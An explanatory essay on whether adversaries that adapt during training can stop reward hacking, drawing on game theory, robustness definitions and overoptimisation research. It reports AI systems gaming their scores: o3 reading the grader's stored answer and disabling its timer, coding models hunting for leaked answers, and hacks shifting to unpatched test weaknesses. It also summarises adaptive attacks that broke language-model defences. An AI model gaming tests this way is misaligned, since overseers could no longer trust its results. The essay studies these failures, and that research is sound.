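# Do adaptive adversaries during training stop proxy exploitation?

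## The claim that a responding objective is harder to game

Proxy exploitation, or reward hacking, occurs when an AI system raises the score it is trained to maximise in ways that do not serve, or that harm, its designers' goal. The score is a proxy because it is a measurable stand-in for that goal. A standard example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that the AI company OpenAI used to test its training methods. Human players understand that the aim is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the trained program circled in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20 percent more than human players did on average, despite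 catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way along the track.

### Why training relies on proxies

The boat program learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more of it. Training adjusts the program's policy, the rule that picks an action in each situation (for a language model, the next piece of text). *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, gives the example of a household robot that earns reward for moving a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. What the mug's owner wants affects training only through these rewards. If circling a lagoon earns more reward than racing, training makes circling more likely.

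Researchers often can't reward the real goal directly. In NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, the player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carrying it back to the surface. Software can easily detect a win, but wins are so rare that a program rewarded only for winning would have nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore commonly train on the game's score, which counts monsters killed, gold collected and levels descended. Dharna and colleagues recount that in a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring programs stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over. Other goals, such as a suitably polite tone in conversation, are hard to define precisely.

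Goodhart's law, a maxim from economics, is the usual name for proxy exploitation. It holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with an office-cleaning robot. The amount of bleach the robot uses might ordinarily track its success, but if training rewards it for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain, and the correlation would no longer hold.

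Developers often train a language model to raise a score given by a second trained network, the reward model. They first train the reward model on people's comparisons of pairs of answers, so that it gives the preferred answer the higher score. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a high score typically goes together with real quality early in training. They write that strong optimisation then pushes the language model towards kinds of output that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score follows superficial features such as length or an authoritative tone.

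OpenAI saw a harmless version of this in ChatGPT, where use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2 percent of the datasets audited, the signal tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins above answers to the same problem that didn't. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses and two thirds of its mentions of goblins, but the habit also spread to other responses. Nothing in the reward signal corrected the error, so users and employees had to notice it, and staff had to find the cause, remove the signal and filter the training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it had the same habit.

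### The proposal of 2016

The reward in each of these cases was a static objective, a scoring rule that does not change in response to what the trained system does. Under the heading "Adversarial Reward Functions", Amodei and colleagues argued that the learner (the system whose behaviour the training is meant to improve) already has an adversarial relationship with its reward function, because it will use any flaw in the reward that raises its score. The learner may be a highly capable agent, but its reward is only "a static object" and cannot react when the learner games it. They suggested that if the reward function were also an agent and could explore the environment for itself, it "might be much more difficult to fool". For example, a reward agent could search for situations that the learner rates as high-reward but a human labels as low-reward.

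In that example, the reward agent finds the disputed cases, but a person decides them. This gives the design a source of ground truth, meaning evidence about the real goal that neither trained system can alter. Some later designs rely less on human judgment. Wang and colleagues describe "self-rewarding" methods in which one model produces the answers and also judges them.

Amodei and colleagues wrote that the checking agent would have to be more powerful than the learner "in a somewhat subtle sense", but they did not explain that sense. The condition might require greater general ability, which would be hard to arrange when the learner is meant to be the most capable system in existence. A more hopeful reading is that finding one flaw takes less skill than producing flawless work, much as a reader can catch a plot hole in a novel he could never have written. On that reading, the proposal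 relies on an old intuition in computing that checking a solution is easier than finding one. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), from the group behind Alibaba's Qwen models, argues that for programs that write software, producing an elaborate candidate solution has become easier than verifying it reliably. If that is right, the condition is harder to meet than it looked in 2016.

A responding objective is one of ten "preliminary" approaches to reward hacking in the paper, and another points the opposite way. Under "Reward Pretraining", developers would train the reward function in advance and then freeze it, so that the learner could not influence it. The paper acknowledges that freezing gives up any chance to learn more about the reward later, which may create weaknesses of its own. Still, the two approaches are in tension, because the learner can affect an objective that responds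 to it.

### The contest as a formula

Amodei and colleagues compared their reward agent to a generative adversarial network. This is a pair of neural networks in which a generator produces, say, images, and a discriminator estimates whether a given image came from a collection of real ones or from the generator. The two train together and pull in opposite directions. In general form, with a learner and an adaptive adversary (a second system, updated during training, that earns reward for exposing or penalising the learner's failures), the contest is

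$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\phi}\ L(\theta,\phi)$$

Here θ stands for the learner's adjustable settings, φ for the adversary's, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the adversary exposes more of the learner's failures. In the inner part of the formula, the adversary picks the settings that make L as large as possible for a given learner. In the outer part, the learner picks the settings that make this worst case as small as possible. In the image example, as described in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), L is high when the discriminator gives real images a high probability of being real and generated images a low one. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on these networks calls the simplest version a zero-sum game because the two sides' losses always add up to zero.

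The cleaning robot illustrates how the inner "max" is supposed to make an objective harder to game. Suppose the robot loses 2 points for the effort of cleaning up a mess and none for throwing a rug over it. A checker can glance at the floor or lift the rugs, and the robot loses 10 points if the checker finds a mess under a rug. If the checker only ever glances, hiding the mess loses no points, so training favours the rug. If the checker picks whichever inspection hurts the robot's score most, hiding loses 10 points and cleaning still loses 2, so training favours cleaning. The numbers are invented, but the example also shows a limit. If the checker can't lift rugs, the 10-point penalty never applies, however cleverly the checker chooses among its glances.

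In practice nobody computes the inner maximum exactly. Developers adjust the learner and the adversary a little at a time, so the learner trains against the current adversary, which may be much weaker than the strongest possible one. The adversary also controls different things in different fields. It may set the score, alter the pixels of an image, play the other side in a board game or write the questions a chatbot must answer.

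### Five premises

The 2016 passage is a single paragraph, and it leaves unstated most of what would have to be true for the cure to work. To get from "the adversary adapts" to "the learner stops exploiting the proxy", the argument needs five premises:

1. Proxy exploitation arises because the objective cannot respond to the learner.
2. The adversary searches everywhere that the learner can exploit.
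3. A correction made for one exploit carries over to exploits that nobody has yet seen.
4. The contest settles.
5. The two sides stay opposed.

An adversary that falls short on one of these might still be worth training because it would reduce exploitation. Most people are drawn to the stronger claim that adversaries end exploitation.

Even the diagnosis in premise 1 is open to question, partly because of evidence in the paper that proposed the solution. Amodei and colleagues list six sources of reward hacking, and several have little to do with a fixed objective. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and rewriting the reward every day would not help if each version relied on the same camera. A 2017 experiment, which Dharna and colleagues retell, comes close to this case. People repeatedly compared short clips of a simulated robot hand, and the researchers inferred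 the reward from their choices, so the objective kept responding to what the hand did. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, where it only looked as though it was grasping. The researchers solved the problem by giving the people more information, in the form of visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

Premise 2 concerns what the adversary can access. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports asking OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The model's code searched the scoring software's memory, found the correct answer that the scorer had already computed, and returned it. It also disabled the mechanism the scorer needed to measure the true running time. In another attempt, o3 redefined the test for equality so that every comparison came out true. An adversary that read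 only final answers would have seen correct results at very high speed. To catch these exploits, it would need access to the scoring code and to the learner's steps, since the learner could act on both.

How the learner behaves after training depends on premise 3. If each correction removes only the exploit that the adversary found, adversarial training is just a faster way of patching exploits one at a time, and the learner keeps any that were never found. Patching by hand has had discouraging results. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) describes a "whack-a-mole" pattern, in which each fix tends to be followed by new forms of gaming along dimensions that nobody was monitoring. An adversary may do better because it can try far more exploits than any team of engineers, and at some point doing the task properly may become the easiest way left to score well. Whether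 training ever reaches that point has to be tested with an adversary that the learner has not met before.

Premise 4 has some mathematical support, under conditions that real systems do not meet. The two sides settle when they reach an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing alone. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* reports a proof that the image contest converges to its equilibrium if both players can adjust their whole input-to-output behaviour directly. The tutorial states that the proof does not apply to real players, which are deep neural networks that training can change only through their internal weights. Convergence matters because developers have to stop training at some point and release the learner as it is. If the two sides are still changing in response to each other, the released version may be good against the latest adversary but have lost its defences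 against an earlier one.

The formula builds in premise 5 because both sides are scored on a single number, L, and one side gains exactly as much as the other loses. Training set-ups usually add terms to each side's reward or bring in a third system as judge, and either change can create outcomes in which both sides do well. Wang and colleagues describe policies and evaluators that adapt to each other and often converge on shared blind spots. Rewarding both sides for this is enough to produce it, even if neither intends it.

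### Evaluators that evolve with the policy

The responding objective was once one suggestion among ten and is now a family of training methods. Wang and colleagues devote part of their survey to "evaluator–policy co-evolution", in which developers keep updating the evaluator while the policy trains, including by training reward models directly against the policy. Their reason is a version of premise 1. As a policy improves, its outputs move away from the examples a fixed evaluator learned from, and the evaluator becomes unreliable on the new outputs. They also warn that if the two sides adapt too closely to each other without an outside constraint, both can collapse into shared shortcuts. Wang and colleagues therefore call for outside data on human preferences or strict competition between the sides.

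The Qwen Team argued more strongly for moving objectives, concluding that no fixed reward function can stay effective as the policy grows more capable. On three sets of software-repair tasks, a judge of task quality and a monitor of the model's behaviour together cut the share of tasks solved by cheating from 28.57 to 0.56 percent, while the share solved cleanly rose from 40.22 to 60.53 percent. These effects are large, but the team built the monitor after studying how its models cheated, so the result is better evidence for revising an objective than for letting a learned adversary revise it.

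Reports disagree about how much current models cheat. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave leading models unseen programming problems in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model tried to find it anyway, most often on the hardest problems, by searching the project's history, its stored data and then the rest of the file system. A month later, Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covered a report that found the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often, and no remedy that keeps working as capabilities grow rapidly. Falling rates are also hard to interpret. METR cautioned in 2025 that evaluators would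 need to look more carefully if blatant cases stopped appearing, because penalizing the cheating a monitor catches also favours the cheating it misses.

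## How to tell whether exploitation has stopped

Developers who report that training has stopped proxy exploitation may mean any of four things. Suppose OpenAI's engineers had retrained the boat program that circled in a lagoon. They could then report that:

1. The known exploit no longer pays. Circling those three targets now earns less than racing.
2. Variants of it fail. Moving the targets, or adding a second lagoon, doesn't set the boat circling again.
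3. A fresh adversary fails. The engineers freeze the finished program and train a new adversary, which had no part in the program's training, to find tracks on which the boat abandons the race. It finds none.
4. The real goal improves on a measure that nobody used in training. For example, the boat finishes sooner by a clock that never affected its reward.

Passing one of these tests doesn't guarantee passing the next. A boat that crawls along the correct route could pass the first three without finishing any sooner. A faster boat might still circle in a lagoon that the timed runs didn't cover.

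Closing one exploit can leave similar ones open. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to score well under simulated regulations in fields such as finance and immigration. After each round, their software wrote a rule against every loophole that had succeeded, and any plan that broke a rule scored zero. The model still kept finding subtler loopholes, and the process never settled. The test was severe because the reward included a bonus for beating the best score so far.

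In research on evolving programs, *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) uses "historical progress" for improvement against past competitors and "global progress" for improvement against all competitors, including any the program never met. Selecting programs that do well against a limited set of test opponents doesn't guarantee global progress.

Models can exploit less without getting better at their tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests language models that use software tools. Measures such as protecting the scoring system and restricting access to files cut the exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, but neither harmed nor improved task success, which stayed at about 83 percent.

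### Exploitability

Game theory has an exact version of the test with a fresh adversary. In a two-player zero-sum game, the value of the game, v\*, is the average payoff that a player can guarantee with the best possible strategy. The exploitability of a strategy π is the amount by which it falls short of that value against the worst opponent for it:

$$\delta(\pi) = v^* - \min_{\pi'} v(\pi,\pi')$$

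Here v(π, π′) is the average payoff to a player who uses π against an opponent who uses π′. An opponent who minimizes this payoff plays a "best response" to π.

Take a rock-paper-scissors player who chooses rock 50 percent of the time, paper 25 percent and scissors 25 percent. A win earns 1 point, a loss costs 1 and a tie earns nothing, so the value of the game is 0. Against an opponent who always plays paper, the player loses with rock, ties with paper and wins with scissors:

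$$0.50\times(-1) + 0.25\times 0 + 0.25\times 1 = -0.25$$

The player breaks even against constant rock and gains 0.25 a round against constant scissors. An opponent who mixes the three moves gets an average of their results, so the best response is constant paper, which wins 0.25 a round, and the player's exploitability is 0.25.

If the player then trains against constant paper and moves to 25 percent rock, 25 percent paper and 50 percent scissors, constant paper loses an average of 0.25 a round, so the known exploit no longer works. But constant rock now wins an average of 0.25 a round, so the exploitability is unchanged. It falls to zero only if the player mixes all three equally.

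Ordinary match results can hide such weaknesses. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that a rock-paper-scissors player who always chooses rock will tie on average with one who picks each move equally often at random, although anyone who notices the habit can win every round. Similarly, they found that in Leduc poker, a miniature form of poker, a program with almost no exploitability won only 30 percent of the reward available against a weak opponent, because its strategy protected it from losses but did not seek out the opponent's mistakes.

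Nobody can compute the best response in large games, because an exact calculation has to visit every decision point, and one common form of poker has about 10^160 of them. Timbers and colleagues instead froze a game-playing program and used reinforcement learning to train an opponent against it. The opponent's winnings give a lower bound on the program's exploitability, since a better opponent might win more.

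A lower bound of zero can mean very little. In chess, the trained opponent learned to beat an early version of a program but not the later versions. Timbers and colleagues suspected that it never won a game against the later versions and so had no wins to learn from. Yet the finished program was far from unbeatable, since it couldn't defeat Stockfish, a standard chess engine, at any setting above level 5.

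Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard an exploit is to find. A strong chess program that loses to one brilliant line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggested looking at how much training an opponent needs before it starts to win.

### Three definitions of robustness

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) give three definitions of robustness, one of which is based on the resources an attack requires. They wrote the definitions for programs that play the board game Go, but intended them for AI agents more generally. The formal versions are in the appendices to the paper's longer 2024 edition.

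A program is human-robust if no adversary can lead it into game-losing blunders that a human would avoid. In the precise definition, a hypothetical all-knowing observer picks moments at which a person of ordinary skill takes over from the program. The program fails if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately get a substantially better result. The boat in the lagoon fails this test because almost anyone who took the wheel would steer back to the course.

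Training-compute robustness is the smallest amount of computation needed to train an adversary that beats the program at a chosen rate, using no more computation per move than the program does. Experiments can only give an upper bound. If an attacker succeeds after 100 days of computing, the true figure is at most 100 days, and a cleverer method might need ten. Even without an experiment, we know that an adversary that wins half its games never needs more training computation than the program did, because a copy of the program would win half.

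Inference-compute robustness is the rate at which a program's results against an adversary improve when the program gets more computation for each move. A robust program should be able to use the extra time to find and correct its mistakes. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues measured how quickly the program improves against a copy of itself whose computation stays fixed.

A program can do well by one definition of robustness and badly by another. Given more time, some of the defended Go programs improved quickly against certain adversaries, but those adversaries took little compute to train and exploited blunders that an amateur would avoid. A claim of robustness therefore needs to specify which definition it uses and how much compute the attacker and the program each had.

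### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

Much of the published evidence for defences comes from fixed tests, in which researchers collect attacks that worked on earlier systems and count how many still work. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 defences for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Some were meant to stop users from obtaining forbidden content, and others to stop outsiders from planting instructions in material that a model reads. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero.

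Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences with methods adapted to each one, using automated search and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Success rates exceeded 90 percent for most defences, and none proved robust. Several of the defences had trained the model on example attacks, which was meant to help it resist unseen ones too. The team checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they had not just fooled the automatic scorer.

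A fixed test overstates safety because its attacks were chosen without knowledge of the defence, while the defence's designers can usually study the attacks. A standard automated attack with a small budget is only a little better, since it isn't tailored to the particular defence. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power to find out whether each defence could be broken at all. The resulting success rates don't show how much protection a defence gives against someone with less time and money, which is closer to what training-compute robustness measures.

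Attack success rates are also easy to compare wrongly. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a comparison is fair only if the rates estimate quantities that make sense to compare and measure them validly. Suppose an attack works on 10 percent of independent attempts. A researcher who allows one attempt per request will report 10 percent, while one who allows eight and counts the request as a success if any of them works will report about 57 percent. If the 57 percent was measured before training and the 10 percent after, the defence will look very effective even if training changed nothing.

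### When the training adversary stops winning

The current adversary's success rate is the easiest number to collect during adversarial training, but it can fall for several reasons. The learner may have become stronger, the adversary may have become weaker, or the adversary may have narrowed its efforts to a few tricks that the learner already handles. The rate also depends on the choice of examples, because in robust overfitting the learner improves on its training examples while getting worse on new ones.

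A learner can weaken the adversary it trains against. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) studied image classifiers trained on pictures that a quick, one-step calculation had altered to cause mistakes. The calculation uses a classifier's own internal workings, so the altered pictures should normally fool that classifier more often than pictures altered using a different one. But one trained classifier made errors on only 26.6 percent of pictures altered using its own workings, compared with 36.3 percent of those altered using an undefended classifier.

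Training had distorted the information the adversary used to calculate its attacks, which made them weak. The classifier had therefore lowered its training loss while remaining vulnerable to better attacks. Tramèr and colleagues linked this to reward hacking as Amodei and colleagues had described it. Adversarial training can therefore itself be subject to proxy exploitation, at least when the adversary depends on something the learner can change.

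Narrowing is harder to see because an adversary can narrow and grow stronger at the same time. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) describes three separate runs in which an attacking language model and a defending one trained against each other for 12 rounds. The attacker was rewarded only for success, not for variety. Tava measured how much the attacks written for the same request differed in meaning. By the end, the attacker kept only 61 to 63 percent of its original variety, but its success rate against a frozen copy of the defender had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points.

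If an attacker uses fewer and fewer kinds of attack, a defender that trains against it may learn to block only those. The attacker's success rate could then collapse while other kinds of attack remain untried. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* raises a more encouraging explanation for the narrow attacks of one of its Go adversaries, which is that training may have removed so many weaknesses that only a narrow attack still works. Measuring the variety of attacks isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

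Freezing one side helps to separate the causes. *CoDeL* (2026) describes training an attacker and a defender together to protect against planted instructions. The attacker's success rate fell from 29.4 to 3.2 percent over ten rounds. When the researchers froze the defender and trained only the attacker, the success rate rose from 27.3 to 66.2 percent, so the training method could produce strong attackers. But this doesn't show that the final attacker in the main run was strong, because the control trained a different attacker. A more direct check would test the main run's final attacker against the defender from the first round. If it succeeded less often than the original attacker did, some of the fall would be due to a worse attacker.

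Another check is to test the defender against an attacker from a separate training run. *Peer Pressure* (2026), which trains models to attack and defend software, did this using vulnerable code written by such an attacker. The defender scored 62.3 percent on a measure where guessing would score 50. The researchers declined to compare this with their baseline's 59.3 percent because the baseline had faced different test items. The outside attacker had never trained against this defender, so it could not have developed habits that suited the defender, but it also had no chance to learn the defender's weaknesses. A new attacker trained against the frozen defender would be a harder test.

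Even a fresh adversary can get stuck during training and miss an exploit. In Go, three intermediate versions of one program looked unusually robust until a later adversary beat them all. Tseng and colleagues attributed this apparent robustness to problems in the earlier adversaries' training. If several fresh adversaries with different starting points and methods all fail to find an exploit, that is therefore much better evidence than the failure of one.

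### The gap between the proxy and the real goal

In rock-paper-scissors, the score is the goal. Most training uses a proxy for the goal, and a learner that no adversary can beat on the proxy may still do poorly on the real goal. To measure this gap, researchers need some access to that goal, which for language models usually means expensive human judgments.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by using a large reward model in place of the humans. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). It scored both answers in each of 100,000 pairs and labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score,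 which they never used as the language model's reward.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In both cases the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Two formulas fitted the gold score R:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

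The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised model's outputs have moved from the original model's. α and β depend on the proxy and the method, so each formula has its own pair. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at the start, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance.

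Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher, but making the language model larger barely changed the amount of over-optimisation.

The formula for reinforcement learning also gives a rough estimate of what a changing objective could achieve. Suppose developers train a new proxy on fresh labels k times and cover a distance of d/k with each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gold score is

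$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

Retraining over k rounds therefore adds βd log k. This gain grows slowly. Ten rounds add about 2.3βd, and a hundred rounds add only twice that. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they expected it to fail once the steps became very short. It also assumes fresh labels from the gold model in every round, which an adversary trained only on existing data would not supply.

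They found no comparably neat rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, returned to that question with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They found that the gain in gold score grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the permitted divergence from the original model. Once K passes log M, further optimisation brings no more real improvement and risks exploiting the proxy. Data is a costly way to raise the limit. If 10,000 comparisons support a certain amount of optimisation, supporting twice as much takes about 100 million.

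Both experiments treat the gold model's score as the truth, so neither can measure a difference between the labels and what people want. Human labels do sometimes differ in this way, as when labellers were fooled by a robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object. Gao and colleagues also warned that their proxies might resemble the gold model more closely than a real reward model resembles human judgment.

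"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (2022) also warns that its curves might break down for models that can actively manipulate the proxy, which its own models were too weak to do. By 2025, METR had observed o3 rewriting the test that was supposed to grade it. The 2022 curves are therefore a poor guide to how far developers can safely optimise a model like o3.

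## What remains fixed when the adversary adapts

A static objective does no harm if it ranks outcomes correctly, although the first premise attributes proxy exploitation to an objective's inability to respond to the learner. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a single score can capture the right ordering for a particular task. The danger arises when the score omits or misvalues information and an optimiser can exploit the error. Wang and colleagues list static evaluation as one of three causes of reward hacking, along with compressing a complex goal into a simple signal and optimising without constraint. If the problem is missing information, an objective that responds to the learner helps only when its responses add that information. Whether they can depends on the adversary's role.

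### Three jobs for an adversary

In the adversarial training of image classifiers, the adversary supplies hard inputs by altering each picture to provoke a mistake, typically within a limit on how far each pixel may change. That limit stays fixed, and so does the judge, which is the rule or model that decides which side succeeded. Here the judge is the correct label of the original picture. If the limit allows only small changes to pixels, the classifier gets no practice with rotated pictures.

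An adversary may instead be the scorer, such as the discriminator in a generative adversarial network or a reward model that developers keep retraining while the policy learns. The scoring changes, but the real images or human labels used to train the scorer stay fixed. If labellers preferred confident answers to correct ones, a perfectly trained scorer would reward confidence, and more training on the same labels would not correct this.

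The adversary may be the opponent in a game, as when a Go program plays against a copy of itself. The opponent's moves change, but the rules that decide who won stay fixed. If the goal is to win, the proxy is the same as the goal, so every weakness the opponent exposes is real. Few tasks have such rules. When one language model attacks another and a third judges the result, the judge's verdict replaces the rules, and the attacker can win by fooling the judge.

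One system can do several of these jobs. The reward agent that Amodei and colleagues imagined would both search for disputed situations and set the reward, while a person's labels stayed fixed. When one model writes tests for another model's code, the fixed part can be a set of reference solutions that every valid test must accept.

The formula for the contest leads to a stronger conclusion. Its inner part, the worst loss that any adversary could inflict, depends only on the learner's settings θ:

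$$F(\theta)=\max_{\phi} L(\theta,\phi)$$

A perfect adversary would switch from one check to another as the learner changed, but the loss for each behaviour would stay the same. For the cleaning robot, hiding a mess would always have a higher loss than cleaning it up. The learner therefore faces a static objective, which is harder to game than a single check because a behaviour has to pass every check the adversary could choose.

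Premise 1 is therefore wrong as stated. Whether an objective is rigid or responsive does not determine whether it is safe. Problems arise when the available checks all miss the same thing.

### Ten units of effort

Suppose a language model has ten units of effort to spend on an answer. Each unit buys 1 point of quality, 4 points of length or 3 points of flattery. The user benefits only from quality, q, but the reward model also gives half a point for each point of length, ℓ, and flattery, f:

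$$\text{score}=q+\tfrac{1}{2}\ell+\tfrac{1}{2}f$$

The score is a weighted sum, so the model maximizes it by putting all its effort into whatever raises it most per unit of effort. The table gives the score for each choice as the scorer improves.

| What the scorer has learned | All effort on length | All effort on flattery | All effort on quality | Value to the user of the top-scoring answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
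| Nothing yet | 20 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| To ignore length | 0 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| To ignore length and flattery | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

After the first correction, the developers could truthfully report that padding no longer increases the model's reward. The user would be no better off, because the model would have switched to flattery.

Whether the second correction happens depends on the labels. If labellers compare only long answers with short ones that are equally good and equally flattering, the scorer can learn that length doesn't make an answer better, but it gets no evidence about flattery, however often it is retrained. Correcting for flattery requires pairs in which the more flattering answer is no better, and labellers who recognise that it is no better.

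An imperfect scorer can still make quality the better choice, though. Once the weight on flattery falls below one third, a unit of effort scores less through flattery than through quality. At a weight of 0.3, ten units of effort score 9 through flattery and 10 through quality, so the model chooses quality. But if the model gets better at flattery, so that each unit of effort produces 4 points of it, ten units score 12. The model then chooses flattery again, although the scorer is as accurate as before.

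Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, observed a similar switch in practice. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on competition problems and rewarded it for the share of tests its programs passed. The testing software had three known weaknesses, one of which let a program return an object that counted as equal to any answer. After about 180 training steps, when roughly 40 percent of the model's solutions were hacks, the researchers made several copies of the model and continued training each under a different reward.

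In three of the copies, two of the three weaknesses were repaired and the third was left open. Hacking moved to whichever weakness remained. Sixty steps later, 49 to 61 percent of each copy's solutions exploited that weakness, and it accounted for 85 to 91 percent of each copy's hacks.

Another copy of the model trained on a complete set of tests, and its hacking rate fell from 40 to 3 percent. In another run, the researchers brought the flawed tests back after 80 steps of this training. The rate climbed to 25 percent within 22 steps, whereas the original model had needed 164 steps to reach that rate. Training on the complete tests had reduced the hacking without removing what the model had learned about how to hack. Because the researchers made all the repairs themselves, the experiment doesn't show which weaknesses a learned adversary would have found.

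### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is possible for a proxy to mislead. Let J₁(π) be the average total reward that a policy π earns under the true reward function, and J₂(π) the average under the proxy. The two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

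This means that switching from π′ to π raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are unhackable, and increasing the proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot makes a definite choice about each room.

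Such cases are fragile. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the set of possible policies contains an open set, two unhackable reward functions must rank all the policies identically, unless one of the functions gives every policy the same value. Roughly, an open set leaves room to adjust the probability of each action slightly in any direction. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current step. The result also holds when the policies are restricted to those that are nearly optimal.

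Once the robot can act at random, the proxy that ignores the kitchen, which looked safe before, can rank a worse policy higher. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, every day, and another cleans the kitchen every day and each of the other two rooms on 40 percent of days. The proxy gives the first policy 1 point a day and the second 0.8, while the owner gets 1 point from the first and 1.8 from the second.

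The result is more favorable for a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues found that every true reward then has at least one unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently and still distinguishes between some of them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions for this result. If each policy is represented by how often it takes each action in each state, the policies must not all lie on a single line. Language models can adjust their probabilities almost continuously, so the result about open sets probably applies better to them.

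A hackable proxy may still be good enough. The scorer that gives flattery a weight of 0.3 is hackable because it ranks spending ten units on flattery (score 9, value 0) above spending eight on quality and wasting two (score 8, value 8). But a model that maximises this score spends everything on quality. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition counts every disagreement between the proxy and the goal, including those that training would never reach.

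The theorem still applies when the proxy changes during training, because the scorer at any given moment is a reward function. The proof doesn't directly cover the worst-case objective of a perfect adversary, since the worst of several rewards is generally not the kind of reward function it assumes. But this exception is small. Suppose two policies have the same true value and the worst-case objective ranks one above the other. If the objective has no sudden jumps, a slight change to the higher-ranked policy can make it worth a little less than the other while it still scores higher, which makes the pair hackable. To be safe, such an objective must therefore give equal scores to policies of equal true value. It could match the true reward up to a cap, for example, but nobody could build any objective that meets this requirement without already knowing how the true reward ranks the policies.

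A changing proxy can do much better if each change adds new information about the goal. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled a robot that affects several things a person cares about but receives a proxy that covers only some of them. In their example, the designers of a recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but reward only the first two. All four compete for limited resources, so the system eventually takes resources away from the last two. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that any fixed, incomplete proxy leads to arbitrarily bad results under certain conditions. Roughly, the conditions are that pushing the world too far in any direction becomes impossible or undesirable, and that at least one neglected item can fall far enough.

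The person then replaces the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the items that matter most in the current situation. This guarantees improvement until the items in the proxy matter no more than the most important of those left out. But the guarantee requires a person who knows what matters most at each point, and a robot that wastes nothing and changes the world slowly relative to the updates. If the robot can waste resources, the person can guarantee only that nothing is lost, by switching it off at once. The model contains no adversary, and all the protection comes from the person's knowledge of the real goal and chance to act on it.

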